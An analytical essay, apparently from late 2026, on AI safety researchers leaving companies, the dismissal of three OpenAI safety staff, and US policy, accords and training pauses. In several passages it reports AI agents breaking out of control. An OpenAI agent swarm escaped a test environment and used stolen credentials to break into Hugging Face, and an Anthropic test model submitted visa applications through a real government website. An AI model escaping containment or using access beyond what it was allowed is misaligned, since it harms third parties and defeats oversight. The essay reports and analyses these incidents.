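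The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved senior Preparedness staff into existing teams that cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe specialists spread across several areas, but they differ over whether those specialists still form a team. Outsiders could settle the practical question if they knew whether the group has its own budget and whether its findings can delay a release.

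### Who left in 2026

| Person | Employer and job | Left in 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, led safeguards research | February | Hoped to study poetry |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, AGI safety | August or September | METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining | 8 September | – |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, AGI safety and alignment | September | Helping others to work on AI risk |
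| Robert O'Callahan | Google DeepMind, tools for chip design | 25 September | Debugging tools |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, safety research | Around 1 October (dismissed) | – |

Two of these eight people, Coxon and O'Callahan, were not safety researchers, though an article could easily cite all eight as proof that safety researchers are abandoning the AI companies. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. O'Callahan's team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Their departures took two people away from making AI more capable, and O'Callahan acknowledged that his absence would have only a very small effect.

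Engels and Chughtai did work on safety, but both planned to stay in the field, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before choosing METR, where he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards are adequate. So although the companies' safety teams lost six people, the field as a whole lost between one (Sharma) and four, depending on how many of the dismissed researchers return to safety work.

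Even the timing of an exit can mislead. Mowshowitz reported O'Callahan's resignation in thezvi under the heading of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal private opinions once others have done so. O'Callahan did leave because he thought AI was progressing too fast, but he chose the date to fit a backpacking trip and called the overlap with other resignations a coincidence, according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*. The same article lists Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, among the people who left over safety concerns. A list based on motive can include people from any part of a company, so it doesn't show how many safety staff left.

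### Dismissals

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni and Wang around the start of October. Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

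The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* gives the company's reply in full. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter, but did not say what the breach was. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

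In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thought the reasons first given were probably pretexts, because they differed for each person even though all three meetings took place at the same time. The reasons could also have differed because the three people had done different things. Wiblin also mentioned a later Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals began with a leak investigation, which is closer to OpenAI's account. The public evidence doesn't show which side is right.

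OpenAI similarly fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information. But Aschenbrenner said in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* that OpenAI told him a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent the board about the company's security. The incident just before his dismissal involved a safety document he had shared with outside researchers, which he described as normal practice at the time.

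Even a justified dismissal can affect a company's safety work. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. That claim comes from people in dispute with the company, but it can be checked. If OpenAI's staff publish as much joint work with outside evaluators in 2027 as in 2026, the fear was probably limited or brief.

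### Why a list of exits is not a rate

Suppose a safety team of 100 people loses 20 in a year and hires 40. All 20 departures could make the news, even though the team has grown by 20%, to 120 people. Its attrition rate, the number of leavers divided by the average number employed, is 20 ÷ 110, or 18%. A team of ten that lost two people and hired nobody would produce only two news stories, but it would have shrunk by 20%.

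Headcount can also hide a loss of experience. If the 100 people averaged three years' experience, the team began with 300 years in total. If the 20 leavers had five years each and the 40 recruits had none, the team would have 200 years left, ignoring what everyone learned in the meantime. It would have grown by 20% while losing a third of its experience. Whether that matters depends on the work, but the shortage of senior researchers who can manage beginners suggests that it often would.

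Calculating an attrition rate requires knowing how many people stayed, and companies rarely publish that for their safety teams. The best-known estimate comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained, a loss of 47%. Dividing the 14 leavers by the average of 30 and 16 gives an attrition rate of 61%, assuming OpenAI hired nobody for this work in the meantime.

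Kokotajlo's estimate is informed but rough. He had worked at OpenAI for about two years and still had friends there, but he had left in April, so some of what he knew was second-hand. He decided who counted as working on AGI safety, and the article doesn't say exactly when OpenAI had 30 such staff. His figure is plausible because Goldman's article and Transformer's list together name 16 people who left, though a few worked on policy or other subjects that he may have excluded. His estimate that 16 staff remained is also close to McAleese's later estimate of 15 at OpenAI, though both are approximate.

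Two months later, Fortune repeated the estimate without its qualifications, writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone. Kokotajlo had spoken only of people working on the long-term risks of very powerful systems, and Goldman's article noted that others at the company worked on the safety of current models. He also could not speak for everyone's motives, though he suspected that most of those who left shared his fear that OpenAI was unready for AGI, and he described "people sort of individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

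Figures for whole companies give some idea of ordinary turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees and 67% of OpenAI's were still there two years after joining. That implies Anthropic lost about 11% of its recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%. These figures cover all jobs, and safety staff may leave at different rates. But if the rates were similar, there would be roughly 120 to 200 departures a year in a field of 1,100 people, or two to four a week. The eight departures in the table would be a small fraction of that.

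At an ordinary turnover rate of 18% a year, OpenAI would have lost about five of its 30 AGI safety staff in a full year. Kokotajlo estimated that it lost 14 in less time in 2024, which would be unusual even if he were wrong by several people. No comparable figure exists for 2026, so that year's more famous resignations are much weaker evidence that companies are losing safety staff unusually quickly.

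### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself, and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood them but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

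The newsletter Understanding AI reported a week later that his announcement had over 170 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), written when the count was 169 million, put it at 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation, which implies about 6 million views for Leike. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts how often it displays a post, so it can count the same person several times.

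The attention each resignation received had little to do with how much the person could reveal. By most standards, the earlier resignations deserved more attention than Coxon's. Leike had led a safety team and complained about specific decisions by his managers. Saunders, from the same team, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI. Sharma had led safety research at Anthropic, and wrote in February 2026 that the world was in peril from AI and other risks. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what competition would lead it to do.

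Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings had little effect, but that by September the Hugging Face break-in and an AI breakthrough in mathematics had made people more receptive. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects, without proof, that advocacy groups knew in advance and helped spread the posts. He regards this as normal media work and thinks nobody involved expected such a response. He also believes Coxon was sincere, which carries some weight because Lambert considers human extinction from AI too unlikely to be worth discussing.

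Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this resignation was unusual because people inside the company agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

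Readers could hardly dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee after that, but these replies make it hard to tell how much the resignation itself achieved. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the surge in attention partly to the chief executives who called for a slowdown. The polls and Senate hearing came after the resignation, the replies, the essay and a summer of incidents, so they aren't evidence of what any one of these would have done alone.

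### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. For example, when parents who would have campaigned for better state schools move their children to private ones, the state schools lose their most effective critics and may get worse.

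The same thing can happen to a safety team. Suppose ten people in a company are willing to argue for delaying a risky release, and the four most determined resign. The remaining six may be easier to overrule, and new recruits will meet fewer people who object. Kokotajlo described something like this at OpenAI in 2024. He said that the company was marginalising people who focused on AGI safety, and that the majority's opinion shapes which views seem reasonable inside a company.

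But managers have more reason to listen to objections from researchers who could leave and would be hard to replace. Wiblin argues that AI companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign in public. He is advocating a strategy, but the mechanism he describes is plausible because AI companies compete intensely for a small number of researchers.

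Hirschman also recognised that leaving some organisations offers no escape from what they produce. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people whom the state school educated. In these cases exit may be a way to exercise voice from outside. Coxon would face any catastrophe that Anthropic caused whether or not he worked there, so he had reason to keep arguing. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and told Goldman that its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. By autumn 2026 he was testifying to senators.

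Coxon's exit seems to have done very little harm to Anthropic's safety work, since he had no role in it and had been there for four months. It also prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak. When Leike resigned, OpenAI lost the leader of a safety team and then closed the team, while his public criticism reached a much smaller audience. These two cases suggest that resigning in protest creates the most public pressure, and does the least harm inside the company, when the person leaving has a prestigious job outside safety. Two cases are far too few to establish a rule, and the public mood had changed between them.

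Staff can also voice concerns in large numbers without leaving. In July 2026, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that called for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Their protest would not show up in a count of resignations. If such letters became more common while departures fell, concerned staff might have gained confidence in their influence, or they might have become less willing to give up their jobs. An analyst would have to look at how the companies responded.

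### Who speaks and who stays quiet

The public hears from a small and unrepresentative group of the people who leave, partly for legal reasons. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

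This episode makes it risky to compare the number of protests before and after 2024. Some people who left OpenAI quietly in 2022 or 2023 may have been as worried as Coxon. If more departing staff speak out now, part of the increase may come from the change in their contracts rather than from greater concern among researchers.

Equity affects when people leave as well as what they say. Anthropic employees don't own any of their equity until it starts to vest after six months, and Coxon left two months before that. Earlier protesters had usually left after years in the job, once their shares had vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Several resignations in one month may therefore reflect a shared vesting date. Forgoing Anthropic equity makes Coxon's sincerity more credible, though he still held OpenAI shares from his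 previous job. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* later reported that he had pledged to donate his equity.

When Palisade Research, a non-profit, released interviews about extinction risk with current and former employees of AI companies, most of the speakers were former employees. Mowshowitz attributes this to cultural pressure on current employees and, in some cases, a lack of permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies trying to market themselves by frightening the public would not discourage their own staff from talking. This argument is reasonable, though Hubinger and Marks show that the discouragement doesn't silence everyone.

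News outlets then cover only some of the people who do speak. Editors have little reason to report that a safety researcher left for a shorter commute, or that another started a new job. Someone who left because they had come to think the risks were exaggerated might get some coverage, but they would have less reason to announce it. Reported resignations are good evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but we can't infer much from them about what the typical person who leaves thinks, let alone the typical employee.

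Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will make departures harder to interpret. Staff usually can't sell their shares until some months after a listing, and many of those who become rich may then retire, start companies or give money away. Some will probably mention safety when they leave. Concern about the company's conduct becomes a more likely explanation if safety researchers leave faster than engineers with similar shareholdings, but if both groups leave at the same rate, the money probably matters more.

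## Policy engagement and company commitments

American politicians spent much more time on AI safety after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. In autumn 2026 they held hearings, proposed bills, demanded documents from AI companies and signed an agreement with six of them. Some of these events are much stronger evidence than others that the field is gaining influence. A subcommittee chair can call a hearing almost alone, but a regulator needs a law, a budget, staff and a case that survives in court to stop a dangerous release.

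The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Stage | What it shows | American example, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and hearings | Politicians will spend time on the subject | Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, which ended without agreed next steps |
| Bills | Someone has put a proposal in writing | FRONTIER Act, which one of its two sponsors is rewriting |
| Laws | A majority has accepted a duty or a limit | California's SB 53, in force since January |
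| Money and staff | Officials are able to check whether companies comply | CAISI, with $10 million a year |
| Enforcement | Officials have used their powers against a company | California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November |
| Changed conduct | A company acts differently because of outside pressure | Hard to establish, even for the training pauses of August and September |

Policies often stall between stages because different people control each one. One sponsor is enough to introduce a bill, but a federal law needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature. Congress then decides the budget separately, officials decide whom to investigate, and judges decide whether the case is sound. Governments can also take the stages out of order. California sued OpenAI under general business law, and CAISI had staff and money before Congress had written it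 into law.

### Meetings and hearings

The advocate Nate Soares used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention, according to thezvi. But about six members of Congress came, one after another, to his meeting in Washington and asked very basic questions, including what they should do. This is good evidence of new interest, but the members had not yet chosen anything to support.

Interest sometimes leads to a bill. Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence in September. Their bill has not become law.

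Congressional hearings can continue for years without producing a law. Axios' *Senate Intel gets in on the AI conversation* (2023) describes an open Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in September 2023 at which the chair, Mark Warner, said that Congress must not repeat its failure to regulate social media. Axios judged that lawmakers were "still all over the place on AI". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found many more proposals but still no clear consensus on which could become law.

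Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026. He wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, which put him at odds with much of his party. METR's president asked for more public reporting of incidents and of how well safeguards work. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported that request, but that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

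An observer whose account appeared in thezvi was much more hopeful. He thought every senator there wanted harsher liability and new legislation quickly, and that most understood why it might be dangerous to let AI systems build their successors. One asked whether Congress should simply ban this. Both accounts can be accurate, because senators who agree that something must be done may still want different laws. As the observer acknowledged, these senators were also a small part of Congress. Those who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more worried about it than their colleagues.

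Letters are even weaker evidence, since they need few signatures and nobody has to act on them. On 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, from opposite parties, wrote to urge the White House to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that they had written to the same official a month earlier. Counting both letters would make concern appear to have doubled, but the senators may have written again only because the first letter had little effect.

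### Why counts of bills mislead

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) repeats these figures from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The association wants a single national standard, so a large number of state bills helps its case. The total is also a poor guide to AI safety, because an AI bill may deal with deepfakes or school software rather than losing control of a model.

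A count of AI bills passed also ignores whether each bill strengthens or weakens regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote mattered more to the safety movement than most new laws, but it would not appear in the count. The count would include both the AI law Colorado passed in 2024 and the weaker law that replaced it in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

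A count of AI bills can include the same proposal more than once. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and that he plans to reintroduce it. At the federal level, every unfinished bill expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so a burst of AI bills that month would partly consist of reintroduced bills.

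A bill can be hard to interpret because of who wrote it. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show that the model could foreseeably cause, in the near future, over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

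Anthropic's draft would create duties that the safety movement has long wanted, but it would also override some state laws and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The draft could equally show that a leading company has come to accept safety ideas or that the company is shaping the rules it will have to follow. An analyst would learn more by comparing the draft's thresholds with those in rival bills than by counting the draft.

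### The Great American AI Act

The terms of a bill can change while it stays at the same stage, as happened with one proposal in summer 2026. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of nearly 300 pages of the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law and let federal rules override, or preempt, state AI laws for three years. Leicht describes the draft as offering a more enforceable federal version of the most ambitious state laws in exchange for the preemption that industry wanted.

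Several prominent safety groups rejected the exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes one group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the groups chose this strategy because they believed rising public concern would bring them a better deal later, and because they had allies, such as labour unions and child safety groups, who would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI.

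Leicht thought the harm could be serious, because politicians who want to work on AI safety may avoid the issue if a compromise leads to a hostile advertising campaign against them.

Events since then have mostly favoured the groups that waited. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and would stop states from imposing new duties on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave state laws in place if they protect people more than the federal one does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models.

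The summer's incidents and the Democrats' victory in the November elections probably did more to improve the terms than the advertisements did. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), he hoped to pass the summer's bill before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January. If he fails, Trahan can advance her version in a friendlier House. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

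Support for action can also create obstacles. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. As of December 2026, the summer's negotiations over preemption have produced a better draft from the safety movement's point of view, but no law has passed.

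### What laws have changed

An executive order is quicker to issue than a law and easier to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Treating the order as settled policy would have overstated the field's influence. However, the institute that later became CAISI survived the revocation.

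AI safety proposals can weaken considerably before they become law, as happened in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strong safety bill, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed. The law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the first major event of the kind its supporters feared. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks this gap was a mistake.

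Much also depends on what officials do after a law passes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. California has since passed laws that create a process for approving AI auditors. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state also published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The break-in, which SB 53 did not prevent, may have led California to strengthen its laws.

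Among other states, Illinois requires safety audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly the state will apply it. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although an industry association had asked him to veto it.

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers had just postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. The enforcement power counts as a gain if AI safety is defined as work on advanced models, but the postponement is a serious delay if the definition includes discrimination. The Commission's AI safety unit is small, which limits how many developers it can examine closely.

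### Summits, institutes and their names

International summits belong with meetings and hearings in the sequence because their declarations aren't binding. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies. The next two hosts dropped "safety" from the title and put more emphasis on economic benefits. Paris held the AI Action Summit in 2025, and New Delhi held the AI Impact Summit in 2026.

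Attendance at the AI summits is a bad measure of the field's momentum. The Paris summit was much larger than Bletchley's, but the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. A summit can attract more people because it has widened its subject. The promises 16 companies made in Seoul are easier to assess, since anyone can check which companies published a safety policy and whether they later weakened it.

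Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Many people took this as a retreat. An analyst can check whether an institute has lost a function by comparing its budget, staff, legal powers and work before and after the change.

On that test, Britain's institute has narrowed its work but kept its capacity. It said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which is a loss for people who count AI ethics as part of the field. Its technical staff appear to have grown since. The American institute's budget stayed the same when its name changed. Both institutes test models by agreement with the companies and, as before their names changed, have no legal power to block a model's release.

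Obernolte's bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, though Congress would still have to approve the money separately. This is the largest proposed increase for the institute, and it is odd that the same bill would limit state safety laws.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an extreme case of a new name with almost no change in function. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that the order changes no statute, imposes nothing on companies and contains no penalty. But the order also required officials to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider, and a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover.

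### Investigations and enforcement

Officials can apply existing laws to AI companies before new ones pass. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each was over 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify.

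The inquiry is stronger evidence than the Senate hearing because the companies have to respond. It still falls short of enforcement, since the FTC uses these demands to gather evidence and may never bring a case. thezvi noticed that nobody in the companies or the safety community seemed to object to the investigation. That might reflect wide agreement that the companies need oversight, or it might be because an investigation places little burden on the industry until the agency asks a court to act.

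California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this was a public nuisance and an unfair or fraudulent business practice. The suit applies general law to an event that the state's own AI safety law had missed.

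The lawsuit is also a financial risk for California. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A government that risks upsetting such a company shows more commitment than one that publishes a letter. The court may still reject the claim, and even if California wins, OpenAI may not change how it tests its models.

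More enforcement staff can work against safety rules as well as for them. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes a memorandum directing the task force to preserve public safety, but also to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". A year earlier, President Trump had ordered the department to set up a group whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and the department sued over Colorado's law. An analyst should ask whom the new lawyers are suing before treating the task force as a gain for the safety field.

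The government's incident-reporting rule looks weaker in practice than the headlines suggest. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement named no penalty for companies that don't report them.

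Within days the force put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Hoefer thinks incident reporting could become an important part of AI governance. It would also be measurable if the government published how many reports it received and how quickly companies sent them.

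### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before the Senate hearing, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page agreement, each company promises to monitor its models and prevent unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

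The accord resembles a safety law in content but is not legally binding. It says that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. Trump called it morally binding, and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could choose to stop being bound. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and three years later Congress had still not turned them into law.

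Supporters can reasonably argue that voluntary commitments sometimes acquire legal force. Arnold & Porter suggest that they can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then hold a careless developer to that standard. The FTC could also find that a company acted deceptively if it advertised an independent audit that never took place.

But voluntary measures can make binding ones less likely. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, said in November that the government wanted a framework that would give Americans confidence in AI companies. He warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). On his account, the administration is acting partly to head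 off a stronger law. If it succeeds, the safety movement's pressure will have produced a weaker measure in place of the law the movement wanted.

The companies' promise to meet regularly and agree on standards carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust cases accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, and these could discourage the cooperation that many safety advocates have asked for, even among companies that want to keep their word. By the end of 2027, outsiders should be able to see whether each of the six companies has named an auditor and a board committee, and whether any auditor has published a finding that embarrassed its client.

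### Company policies and training pauses

A company's written policy and its conduct can move in opposite directions. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it expects to have in place as its models become more capable. Under the new version, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

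Six months later, on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had stopped, for several weeks, some of the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it was pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused a much wider range of work with its most capable models.

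Tracking policies alone would have recorded a retreat in February, while tracking pauses alone would have recorded a breakthrough in August. The two events are compatible because they involved different kinds of stopping. Anthropic's old pledge was to stop when a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, even if rivals carried on. The August pauses were short, covered particular kinds of work and followed failures in the companies' own tests. They don't show that either company would give up its competitive position for the sake of safety.

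Coxon's resignation on 8 September could not have caused the August pauses, nor could the Senate hearing, the accord or the FTC's demands, which all came later. But AI company employees had already sent their July letter about slowing automated AI development, and the FTC had begun its investigation. California announced its own in August. Both companies therefore had reasons to worry about their staff and about legal action before they announced the pauses.

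Ordinary risk management can easily explain the pauses. A company whose agents have broken into another company's systems could face lawsuits, lose customers and suffer the same failure again if it changes nothing. It would have good reason to stop and repair its test environment even if no safety movement existed, just as a drug manufacturer has good reason to halt production after finding contamination, whether or not anyone protests.

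The AI safety field could still have influenced what the companies noticed and how they responded. METR already had people able to investigate the Hugging Face break-in when OpenAI asked for help, and both companies employed researchers who had spent years studying how models get around restrictions. Without these people, OpenAI might have treated the break-in as a routine security fault and resumed training sooner. This is plausible, but the companies hold the evidence for it. If it is true, the influence came more from researchers than from campaigners.

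A pause would be better evidence of outside influence if a company began it because of an evaluator's warning, before anything had gone wrong, or kept to it while a rival caught up. Anthropic's February policy makes the second kind of pause less likely. It would also be a good sign if a company let outsiders decide when it could resume training. OpenAI kept that decision for itself in September, saying it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

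## Public opinion, protest and elections

People who agree that AI companies should slow down may not think the issue matters much, and those who do may not act on it. Pollsters measure agreement by asking which side people take, and salience by asking how important they find an issue compared with others. Action means giving time, money or a vote to the cause. In the United States in autumn 2026, agreement was high, salience was moderate but rising fast, and protests had been tiny.

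### What Americans agree with

At the start of October, thezvi relayed a post in which the betting site Polymarket reported that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Polymarket cited a new national poll but did not name the pollster. "Slowing or stopping" combines two very different views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

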